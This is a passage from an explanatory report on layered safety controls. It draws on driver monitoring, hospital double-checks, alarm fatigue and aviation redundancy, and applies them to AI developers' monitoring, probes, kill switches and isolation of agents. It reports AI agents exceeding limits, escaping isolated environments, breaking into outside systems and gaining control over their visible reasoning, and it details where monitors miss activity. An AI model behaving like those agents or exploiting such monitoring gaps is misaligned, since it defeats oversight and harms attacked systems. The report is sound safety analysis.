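The US and Chinese recalls came after the cars were on the road, whereas UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since September 2024, sets conditions that a driver-assistance system must meet before it is approved. Because the system relies on a human supervisor, it must monitor whether the driver is paying attention, give a warning when the driver stops, and escalate the warning if the driver does not respond. The regulation applies in countries that have adopted it, which include the members of the European Union but not the United States.

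Regulators are already revising it. A UN working party approved amendments and sent them for a vote in June 2026. They would strengthen driver monitoring, but also allow more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres that the car starts itself. According to the meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, Norway's representative welcomed the better monitoring but worried that the other changes would bring these systems too close to automated driving. Another 2026 proposal, also on GlobalAutoRegs, would clarify how a system judges whether the driver is looking at the road.

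Norway had good reason to worry. Better monitoring makes the roads safer if it only makes up for drivers' inattention, but some or all of that gain may disappear if regulators also use the monitoring to justify letting drivers do less.

### Does monitoring keep drivers attentive?

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, reported in 2024 on 14 people who each drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. The drivers quickly learned to respond to the first reminder to pay attention, and the number of warnings that escalated fell by more than half between the first week and the last. But they also learned how long they had between reminders and used that time for other things, so the reminders didn't necessarily make them watch the road.

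The study was small and had no comparison group without reminders, so it cannot show how inattentive the drivers would otherwise have been. It also provides no evidence about crashes. The data NHTSA requested from Tesla would be more useful, but Tesla released further Autopilot updates around the same time, which could also explain any fall in crashes per mile. The case for driver monitoring therefore relies more on the known weakness of unmonitored drivers than on proof that monitoring prevents crashes.

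A company that monitors its own staff should expect them to adapt too. If the coding-agent company checks that engineers open each alarm within five minutes, they will probably learn to open alarms on time, whether or not they review them carefully. The company would learn more by checking whether they made the right decision.

### Does a second person help?

Hospitals have tried adding a second person more systematically than most industries. Many require two nurses to check high-risk medicines before a patient receives them.

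*A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (Douglass et al., 2018) compared how often single nurses and pairs of nurses caught mistakes planted in simulated treatments. All of the pairs noticed that a vial contained the wrong drug, compared with 54% of single nurses. Pairs were also more likely to notice that a dose was wrong for the patient's weight, but only 33% did, compared with 9% of single nurses.

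The benefit of double-checking is harder to find on real wards. Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to children in hospital (*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, 2021). Where the rules required a double check, they found no significant difference in errors between doses checked by two nurses and doses checked by only one. The second nurse rarely checked independently, because the first had usually shared the answer already, for example by reading out the calculated dose and asking for agreement.

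Nurses also double-checked some medicines when no rule required it, and errors were fewer and less serious in those cases. Perhaps they checked more carefully when they had a reason to worry, or perhaps the nurses who asked for help were more careful anyway. An observational study can't distinguish between these explanations. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), a review of 13 studies by Koyama and colleagues, found too little evidence to say that double checks reduce errors more than single checks.

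People who supervise automation tend to follow it even when other information contradicts it, and to miss events it fails to report. Psychologists call this automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. When the automated aid failed to report an event, students who had the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews made about as many of these mistakes as people working alone.

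This makes the second operator in Uber's cars a less certain safeguard than the NTSB's findings might suggest. A second operator would probably have objected to the driver watching television, but if both trusted the car, both might have been looking away when the pedestrian crossed.

### Do more alarms help?

Hospital monitors can alert staff too often. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew et al., 2014) reports on every alarm in five intensive care units over 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, and each bed had 187 audible alarms a day, or about one every eight minutes. Of the 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms that the researchers reviewed, 89% were false.

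Hospital staff who hear many false alarms respond more slowly, turn the volume down or switch alarms off. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, warned in *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013) that between 85% and 99% of alarms did not need action. It had received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents over three and a half years, 80 of them fatal. Alarm fatigue was the most common contributing factor, but some incidents had other causes, such as alarms that were too quiet or improperly set.

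Removing alarms can help. *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen et al., 2014) describes how a cardiac ward in Boston changed its monitors' default settings, removed duplicate warnings and made some low-level alarms require a response. Audible alarms fell by 89%, from about 88,000 a week to 10,000, with no reported harm to patients. A study of one ward could easily miss a rare harm, but the result suggests that most of those alarms were not protecting patients.

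The coding-agent company would therefore have to remeasure its engineers' response rate every time it added a monitor, because the new alarms also take attention away from the old ones.

### Sagan's argument against more guards

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan explained why extra people can make an organisation less safe. He was writing about proposals, made after the attacks of 11 September 2001, to add guards at nuclear sites.

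Some of the new guards might themselves be a threat. If one guard in 1,000 would help a thief, a site with 10 guards has about a 1% chance of employing at least one who would, and a site with 50 has about a 5% chance. A second reviewer with access to the coding-agent company's customer data adds the same kind of risk, though usually a small one.

Sagan also argued that people shirk when they share a responsibility, because each expects someone else to notice the problem. They would have to shirk a fair amount to cancel the benefit of a second check. Suppose one person working alone misses 10% of mistakes. Two people whose misses are independent do worse together only if each misses more than about 32%, since 0.32 × 0.32 is just over 0.10. If they also tend to miss the same mistakes, as the nurses who shared their answers might, much less shirking would make the second check worthless.

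His other concern was overcompensation. An organisation that feels better protected may take more risk, for instance by running a reactor faster or keeping dangerous material at more sites. Uber's designers did something similar when they treated the operator as a reliable backup. They suppressed emergency braking for one second, partly because she was there to take over, and this made the system more dependent on her.

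Sagan relied on theory and particular cases, so he could not say how often these effects outweigh the benefit of redundancy. They don't always, since the nurses in the simulation caught more mistakes in pairs. His argument is a reason to test a second check under working conditions. It is weaker when both checks are machines, because the presence of one doesn't make the other less thorough, though the people who rely on both might still become less careful.

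### When a second check works

The hospital studies suggest that the second person should redo the work rather than confirm the first person's answer. A second nurse can calculate the dose from the prescription before seeing the first nurse's figure. At the coding-agent company, a reviewer could decide whether a command is safe before seeing the monitor's or a colleague's assessment. This takes longer, so the company should save it for commands that could do serious damage. Each reviewer should also record a separate decision, so that neither can assume the other was responsible.

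Like anyone who responds to an alarm, a second person needs enough time and the authority to stop the system. Even a perfectly attentive passenger in the Tempe car could not have acted on an alert that came 0.2 seconds before impact.

Reviewers stay more alert when they regularly find something. Airport security services therefore insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans and tell screeners afterwards whether they caught them. The coding-agent company could add harmless imitations of dangerous commands to its reviewers' queue, marked so that the system can never run them. If reviewers miss 30 out of 100, the company can estimate that they miss about 30% of real dangerous commands, which it could not learn from how quickly they clear the queue. The estimate will be too low if reviewers learn to recognise the imitations, so someone has to keep making new ones.

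## What have AI developers added where a control was weak or missing?

AI developers have mostly compensated for weak controls by adding software, with people reviewing only the cases it flags. Much of the public detail comes from OpenAI, whose agents got past several of its safeguards in 2026. Most results come from the companies' own tests, so they are better evidence of what the developers added than of how well it works.

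### Coding agents without step-by-step approval

Anthropic's auto mode, in which a classifier replaces most of the user's approvals, is the closest real case to the coding-agent company. Anthropic ran its own tests of the classifier, but it published the 17% miss rate on real overeager actions, so other companies can use that rate in their own calculations.

OpenAI added a detective control to the coding agents its own staff use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor that reads each session after it ends, including the agent's written reasoning, and sends suspicious cases to people.

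By March 2026 the monitor had run for five months and read tens of millions of sessions, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (2026). None triggered the most serious kind of alert. About 1,000 triggered a moderate one, which is fewer than one session in 10,000. Many of those came from staff trying to provoke bad behaviour.

These numbers could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor rarely detects it when they do. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure the monitor's miss rate on real work. OpenAI also said the monitor had found cases that would probably have gone unnoticed otherwise, so it adds some protection.

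Monitoring also can't catch problems in traffic that is never reviewed. OpenAI said in March that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. In July and August, two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the company's internal monitoring. According to the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI, they found that about 10% of the traffic OpenAI meant to monitor from Codex, its coding agent, may have gone unreviewed between May and July.

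Suppose a monitor reads only 90% of harmful sessions and catches 95% of those it reads. It then catches 85.5% of all harmful sessions and misses 14.5%, almost three times the 5% miss rate that a test on recorded sessions would show.

METR and Redwood tested the version OpenAI had used until 21 July, and OpenAI could withhold information it considered confidential. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses they found and is still working on one. METR first wrote that OpenAI had fixed them all, then corrected this a week later.

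### OpenAI's long-running model

A control that examines one action at a time works less well when an agent works alone for days. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company encountered this problem with an internal model designed for very long tasks.

Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction and went back to the user. The new model often kept trying and sometimes went beyond the limits staff had set. Each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not revealed these failures.

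OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long sessions. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user, who then examines what happened and decides whether to continue. OpenAI then restored limited access.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. It reported that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that all the misses were of low severity, but it gave no numbers. The model does not always behave the same way in a replay, so the before-and-after comparison was inexact.

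The severity ratings are also debatable. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out before it could run. A company that wants to know what its monitor misses should rate each miss by the harm the action could have done.

Several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had seen no serious evasion of its safeguards, but it didn't say how many sessions this covered. By the rule of thumb for random audits, even 1,000 sessions without a serious evasion would be compatible with a true rate of about three in 1,000, and that assumes the monitor would have detected every case.

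In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the AI commentator TheZvi welcomed OpenAI's decision to take the model down, but warned that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". This is a fair objection to the new tests, which cover failures that have already happened. It applies less to the monitor, which checks for any sign that the model is getting around a restriction. But OpenAI's replay used old failures, so it is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle new ones.

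The new arrangement also relies on the user to decide whether a paused session should continue, and the user is often the person who most wants the task finished.

### Evaluations without behavioural monitors

Developers sometimes reduce a model's safeguards on purpose to find out what it can do. OpenAI did this in July 2026 for an internal test of cybersecurity skills, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. The monitors that look for misaligned behaviour were not running either. This left the isolated test environment as the main protection, but the agents still reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

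At the time, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the training of its most advanced models, which it considered the riskiest work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the monitoring did not cover every run in which a model used tools. The July test had both reduced safeguards and no monitor, gaps that might each have seemed tolerable alone. The FAA requires airlines to consider how faults affect one another to address this kind of combination.

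The company first paused research runs in which advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the models it intended to release. In mid-August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

The rules it published on 18 August say which work needs monitoring and what has to happen after an alert:

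- OpenAI must monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as one it calls Sol.
- For Astra, a more capable model, it must monitor all use with tools. It added this rule on 7 August, after deciding that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities.
- The system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning.
- If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

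Under the last rule, work stops unless someone can justify continuing, even if the teams have not proved that the agent is dangerous. A completion time at a nuclear plant works similarly.

Even when everyone meets these limits, an hour can pass between detection and a pause, and the isolation has to hold until then. OpenAI also strengthened the isolation by separating untrusted work from the internet more thoroughly, so that an agent that compromises one service should not gain access to the internet or to other internal networks.

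### Four stages of review

On 29 October, OpenAI described an expanded version of its monitoring. The system starts with checks that need little computing power and uses more on cases that look suspicious, according to Diario TI and NDTV Profit, an Indian business news outlet.

| Stage | What it does |
|---|---|
| Activation probes | Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity, and accept many false alarms in order to miss less |
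| AI reviewer | A language model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools |
| AI investigator | An agent reads the full history and can run code in isolation; one version looks for security breaches and another for behaviour worth studying |
| Wider investigation | For sensitive work, the system compares the agent's record with network logs and other outside evidence before deciding whether to alert a person |

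The wider investigation adds the most independence, because a network log does not depend on the agent's account of what it did.

OpenAI does not yet know how well the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it sends the AI reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag. This is a version of the random audit with a language model as the auditor. It will underestimate how much the probes miss if the reviewer overlooks some of the same cases.

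The sample is much better for measuring how often the probes miss harmful actions than for stopping those actions. Each missed action has only a one in 20 chance of reaching the reviewer. An agent would have to repeat the action about 60 times for there to be a 95% chance that at least one instance reaches the reviewer. For its most advanced training runs and its internal use of Codex, OpenAI skips the probes and sends everything to the reviewer.

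OpenAI also replayed the recorded behaviour from July with the new monitors on. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This suggests that even a fairly slow response could have prevented the worst of the damage.

But the replay was the company's own test, and it used an incident that engineers had already studied closely. Diario TI noted that nobody had published an independent validation. METR and Redwood had tested the earlier system, so their findings neither support nor contradict the result.

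OpenAI also tests its monitors on simulated attacks and artificial transcripts, but it did not give detection rates in its October account. It did report that monitors based on Sol caught significantly more than those based on two related models, Terra and Luna. This was partly because engineers had tuned the monitor's instructions for Sol. A company that moves its monitor to a different model should therefore revise the instructions and measure the miss rate again.

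### From an alert to a stop

In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is better evidence of fast detection than the July replay because it was a real case, but one success isn't enough to estimate how often the monitors miss incidents.

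The response was much slower, so a monitor twice as fast would have saved only a few minutes. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. The August rules allow 30 minutes to clear a top-priority alert.

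OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. When training resumed on 1 October, OpenAI had cut the models off from the internet, according to the Russian news site The Insider in *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

According to the October account, the response had another gap because only alerts from the most advanced training runs could page someone at any hour. Alerts from other work reached people only during working hours, and internal Codex traffic did not page anyone. Diario TI reported that false alarms had made round-the-clock paging impractical.

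These limits make the replay less reassuring, because the July incident began in an evaluation, not a training run. If a similar alert came at six on a Friday evening and nothing paused the work automatically, it could go unanswered for 63 hours, until nine on Monday morning. The agents in July took about half that time to get from their first escape to Hugging Face. Some critical alerts could already pause work automatically, and OpenAI was developing a safeguard that would pause it whenever nobody cleared a critical alert within 30 minutes.

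On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Every job has an identification number, and the software that runs the models checks with Control Room before producing any output for that job. A monitor that detects a serious problem can trigger a stop itself, and the model then stops producing output for the job within 35 seconds.

OpenAI put this control in the software that runs the models because researchers write and change the code for individual jobs, as Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* explains. The stop therefore works even if a job's code is faulty. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that Control Room refuses all requests if it fails. When OpenAI announced the system, this applied to its most advanced research, and the company planned to extend it to the rest within days. A fault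 in Control Room could then halt a lot of harmless research, but it would not leave models running without a way to stop them.

CIOL points out that Control Room stops the model's output, but the research process around it may keep running. For example, if an agent has already started a program that copies files, OpenAI may need another control to stop that program. CIOL also reported that OpenAI had not published independent test results, the number of jobs Control Room had stopped, or the number stopped by mistake.

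### What the monitoring costs

In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models did. The share varied widely between kinds of work. OpenAI has since altered how the stages work, so the share may have changed.

Developers run a lightweight check first because having a large model review everything would take much more computing power. As an invented example, suppose a reviewer uses as much computing power as the agent to read a given piece of activity, while a probe uses 1% as much. Reviewing everything would double the computing power used. If the probe instead checks everything and flags 10%, and the company also samples 5% of the rest, the reviewer reads 14.5% of the activity. Monitoring then adds about 16% to the agent's computing use, before any further investigation.

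Anthropic and Google DeepMind also use probes as a first stage, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers. It describes the probes as robust enough for everyday use and says they cost orders of magnitude less than classifiers based on language models. These probes look for jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to get around a model's refusals. Success at detecting jailbreaks does not show that the probes can recognise an agent that misbehaves unprompted.

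For the coding-agent company, computing power may cost less than engineers' time. If it spends $200,000 a year running its agent, a 20% overhead adds $40,000. In the earlier example, its engineers spent about 980 hours a year on alarms, which would cost about $98,000 at $100 an hour. A more expensive monitor with fewer false alarms could therefore reduce the total cost.

Delays can be an even greater burden. OpenAI said that securing its research environments had taken substantial engineering work and had delayed its most advanced research. In August, many jobs involving Astra were still waiting for environments that met the new standard. A company without a large research budget would have a strong incentive to grant exceptions, much as some nuclear plants kept their fire watches instead of replacing their barriers.

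### When a model's reasoning reveals less

Many of these monitors read the agent's written reasoning, which helps only if that reasoning reveals what the agent is doing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses the term monitorability for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it.

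When OpenAI introduced its coding monitor in March, a researcher who worked on it argued that OpenAI's models did not seem able to control what they wrote in their reasoning, so they would probably reveal any plan to evade the monitor. By October, OpenAI said that its advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, had gained more control over what their reasoning reveals. Innocent-looking reasoning is therefore weaker evidence of innocent behaviour than it was before, though this doesn't mean that Astra uses the control to hide anything.

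Suppose a monitor that reads a model's reasoning used to catch 90 of every 100 serious cases and now catches only 50. Other controls would have to stop 40 of the 50 it misses, or 80%, to restore the original protection.

Astra also makes isolation, one of those other layers, harder to rely on. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that, with the right tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A model with those skills is more likely to escape an isolated environment. The same advance in capability can therefore weaken both the isolation and the monitor that reads the model's reasoning, which makes it a possible common cause of failure.

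OpenAI tries not to train its models to hide misconduct from monitors, a risk that Google DeepMind also raised in its safety plan. When a monitor flags an example in training, OpenAI therefore keeps it in the training data and leaves the reward unchanged. It checks separately for bad behaviour when it sets rewards, and its proposal for safety cases would prevent automated graders from seeing the models' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

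The drawback is that if the grader misses a harmful shortcut, the model earns its reward even though the monitor caught the problem. OpenAI accepts some risk of reinforcing bad behaviour so that it can keep detecting it. This seems reasonable while monitors depend so heavily on the model's reasoning, but it makes it more important that graders can recognise bad behaviour from actions alone.

OpenAI uses the probes, records of what the model did, network logs and stronger isolation as well as the model's reasoning. A file transfer produces network traffic even if the model leaves it out of its reasoning, so the logs are a useful substitute for detecting that kind of harm. They would help much less with detecting a subtle flaw that the model deliberately wrote into a program.

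OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* also compares how models behave in tests and in real use. It reports that models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, since one might expect a model to behave better when it knows it is being tested. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were informative even though the exact rates did not carry over.

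### Different layers at different stages

On 18 November OpenAI said that it relies more heavily on isolated environments and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access and tests whether the isolation still holds by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. It also said the July incident had shown why isolation alone was not enough.

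Google DeepMind's 2025 plan started from a similar uncertainty. Its use of probes against jailbreaks implements part of its plan against misuse, but is not evidence about misaligned agents. Google did take part, along with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in METR's outside review of the risks from agents that the companies use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. The review is described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and took place before the July incident.

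When OpenAI employees let a model use the internet, internal messages and code, strict isolation is no longer practical, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on system-level controls. It still monitors all internal use with tools.

This makes the later stages depend on how well OpenAI monitored the earlier ones. If monitors miss misbehaviour during training, the model may look better aligned than it is, so OpenAI may give it more access. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors can miss things and that rare failures may take a long time to appear. It also notes that safeguards that block actions make it harder to learn what the model would have done without them. A clean record in an isolated environment is therefore weaker evidence that the model will behave well in a deployment where it has much more access.

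OpenAI's staff do less of the checking once outside customers use a model. The October version of its external monitoring could pause some conversations, but it did not routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's reviewers. It covered only some kinds of request, and the data available to it could be limited if OpenAI had agreed not to keep a customer's data. Business customers could send alerts to their own security teams. If the coding-agent company used such a model, it would still need someone on duty to answer those alerts.

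## What can layered controls guarantee, and how can it be shown?

A customer might ask the coding-agent company what its safeguards guarantee. The company could claim that no single failure is enough to cause harm, that its safeguards fail less often than a stated rate, or that harm cannot happen. Each claim needs different evidence, and the company cannot prove the last one, however many layers it adds.

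The single-failure claim is about design, so engineers can check it on a diagram by removing each component in turn and asking whether something else would still stop the harm. They then switch components off in a test to confirm the diagram. The diagram has to include anything the layers share. Airbus uses diverse software in its flight controls, but *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) attributes a 2008 accident near Learmonth, Australia, to a single algorithm that filtered an A330's sensor data and had no diverse backup.

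A system can pass this check and still fail often if two of its components often fail together. Aviation rules therefore limit the failure rate as well as requiring that no single failure cause a catastrophe. Each potentially catastrophic failure should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Rushby explain how such a number can be derived. A fleet of 100 aircraft might fly about ten million hours in its lifetime. If each aircraft has ten critical systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways, a rate of one failure per billion hours for each way would mean about one catastrophe in the fleet's lifetime.

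Even that rate allows for some harm. Every layer has some chance of failing, and multiplying those chances gives a smaller number but never zero. The company can truthfully say its agent cannot pay a fraudulent supplier if the agent has no access to payments, but then it has removed the hazard instead of guarding against it.

### What clean tests can show

Suppose the safeguards together fail on a fraction *p* of harmful actions. The chance that they stop every one of *n* test actions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 in 10,000 and *n* is 30,000, that chance is about 5%. A company that sees no failures in 30,000 trials can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000. The same calculation gives the 3/*n* upper bound used as a rule of thumb for random audits.

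Each trial has to test the whole system, including the engineers. If the check stops nine harmful actions in ten and an engineer spends ten minutes on each of the rest, 30,000 trials take 500 hours of engineers' time. The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Testing 30,000 rewordings of 100 commands may provide little more evidence than 100 trials, which would support a bound of only 3%.

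A period without failures is weaker evidence of future reliability than it seems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an observer who knows only that a program has run for some time without failing should expect just an even chance that it will run for as long again. Three months without a failure would give the company an even chance of another three, and a one-in-five chance of another twelve.

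The company usually knows more than this, for example that earlier versions worked well. But by a similar calculation, five successes out of five still leave a one-in-seven chance that the next version will fail, even assuming it resembles the earlier ones.

Fixing the failures that tests reveal has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from tests of a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so if the company changes its monitor after a failure, it should be wary of counting the trials it ran before the change.

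Testing cannot establish the most demanding failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered flight software that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years.

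Butler and Finelli's results are less discouraging for systems that act rarely and are quick to test. If the same requirement applied to a program that receives one input a month, and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected testing time would be 16 days. An AI company is partly in this position, because it can simulate a larger number of dangerous commands in an afternoon than its agent would attempt in years.

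In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheaper computing had made much longer tests feasible, and denied that they had ever set one numerical limit for all systems. But they warned that in very long tests, the main doubt is whether the test equipment works and whether the "oracle", which decides if each result was correct, can be trusted. If the company uses a language model as its oracle and the model misses half of the failures, 30,000 apparently clean trials support a bound of only 2 in 10,000.

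### Testing the layers together

Testing each layer separately takes fewer trials than testing them together, but it doesn't show how often they fail together. The company needs 300 clean trials to show that its check misses less than 1% of harmful actions, and another 300 to show the same for its monitor. Multiplying the two bounds gives 1 in 10,000 after 600 trials instead of 30,000, but this is valid only if the layers fail independently. They often don't, as with the Knight and Leveson programs. If two layers each miss 1% of harmful actions, the chance that both miss the same one could be anything from zero to 1%.

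Even a long joint test can miss these shared failures. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, so independence would put the rate of joint failures at around one in ten billion hours. If the real rate were one in ten million hours, engineers could run the versions together for 100 years and probably see no joint failure. They might then conclude that the versions were independent and overstate the system's reliability several hundredfold.

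### A layer simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplication is safe. The idea came from work one of them did in the early 1990s on Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults.

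Let *p*A be the chance that the complex layer fails on a randomly chosen harmful action. Let *p*B be the chance that the simple layer is *imperfect*, meaning that there is at least one harmful action it would fail to stop. The argument then has four steps:

1. If the simple layer is perfect, nothing gets past the pair.
2. If it is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever the complex layer does.
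3. Harm therefore requires both that the complex layer fails on this action and that the simple layer is imperfect.
4. Whether the simple layer is perfect is a fixed fact about it, the same for every action. If we already know *p*A, this fact tells us nothing more about whether the complex layer will fail on this action, so the two chances multiply.

chance that both fail ≤ *p*A × *p*B

Suppose the company's check misses 10% of harmful payments, and engineers think there is a 5% chance that the hard spending cap behind it has a fault. At most 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of harmful payments should then get past both. If the cap were replaced by a monitor that misses 5% of harmful payments, the guaranteed limit would be only 5%, because every payment the monitor misses could be one the check also misses.

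The 0.5%, or 50 out of 10,000 harmful payments, is an average over two different possibilities. There is a 95% chance that the cap stops every payment it is meant to stop, in which case none of the 10,000 would get through. There is a 5% chance that the cap is faulty and may stop none of the payments the check misses, in which case up to 1,000 would get through.

The bound also needs an allowance for causes that defeat both layers, such as a shared misunderstanding of what the layers should prevent. In Littlewood and Rushby's example, the complex layer fails once in 1,000 demands and the simple one has a 1% chance of being imperfect, so the bound is 1 in 100,000. They add another 1 in 100,000 for common causes, which doubles the bound. If the company allowed 1% for common causes, its bound would rise from 0.5% to about 1.5%, and a better cap would hardly reduce it.

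A spending cap or a network block could plausibly be perfect because its rule is short. Engineers can read every line of a program that refuses any payment that would take the day's total above $1,000, test it at the limit and perhaps prove that it works. But the 5% is still a judgement, and Littlewood and Rushby acknowledged that nobody had experience estimating such probabilities.

A learned classifier does not qualify. Once a test reveals a single failure, the layer is known to be imperfect and *p*B is 1, so the bound is no better than for the complex layer alone. Anthropic has published a miss rate for its classifier, so that classifier is known to be imperfect. A classifier with no known misses would be little better, because nobody can inspect its behaviour on every possible input. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, expect formal proofs to be difficult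 for large neural networks, since they have been hard to use even for more modest software. Classifiers can still remove a lot of risk, but the company has to measure how much.

### Perfect monitors of the wrong thing

A perfect monitor can still fail to prevent harm if engineers gave it the wrong rule. In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that moved fuel between tanks was sending correct commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel and could raise a low-level warning, but engineers had designed the warning system to ignore it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that they did this to avoid false alarms.

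They think a better monitor would have checked whether the fuel was properly distributed among the tanks. This would have revealed the problem much earlier, probably with few false alarms. They recommend that monitors check the conditions that make the whole system safe, because individual components often work as specified while the system fails. The coding-agent company might therefore monitor whether customer data leaves its network, as well as whether the check approved each command.

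False alarms can also be dangerous. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, as the pilots tried to recover from a series of stalls. The monitor triggered an automatic reset that temporarily blanked their main instruments. The monitor had followed its rule correctly, so a proof that the software matched the rule would not have prevented the reset.

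A spending cap that wrongly refuses a payment usually causes only a delay, but an automatic shutdown of a hospital's computers could do more damage than the action it was meant to stop. The shutdown would therefore require much stronger evidence that it triggers only when it should.

### When someone is looking for the gap

All these rates depend on harmful actions arriving in roughly the same mix as in the tests. Littlewood and Strigini emphasised in 1993 that a program's reliability depends on the environment where people use it, and that engineers had no way to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another. They had in mind ordinary differences between users, but an attacker changes the mix on purpose.

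Suppose the company's layers share one gap that lets through 1 in 10,000 of the harmful actions in the test set. The measured failure rate is very low, but someone who finds the gap can get through every time. The failure rate reflects the chance of hitting the gap by accident, which matters little once someone is looking for it.

Even an agent that searches at random will eventually succeed if it can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of getting through, the agent has about a 50% chance of succeeding within 139 attempts. A capable agent may need fewer because it can learn from each refusal. Suspending the random agent after three blocked attempts would limit its chance of success to about 1.5%, and such a limit may be easier to add than a better classifier. The limit works less well against an outsider who can practise on another copy of the same product and arrive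 with an attack that already works.

Simple layers have an advantage against a determined attacker because they may have no faults to exploit. If an attacker can always defeat the check, *p*A rises from 0.1 to 1, and Littlewood and Rushby's bound rises from 0.5% to 5%. But there is still a 95% chance that the spending cap has no fault to find, however long the attacker looks. Two classifiers offer no similar assurance, because both almost certainly have gaps and the attacker may find one that they share.

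The company can test for this by paying people to attack the system, or by having a capable model attack it, as OpenAI does with its isolated environments. The 3/*n* rule does not apply here because the attempts are neither random nor independent. The company should report who tried, for how long and with what access. For example, it could report that three specialists failed to get customer data out in two weeks, which is less impressive than a percentage but easier to interpret.

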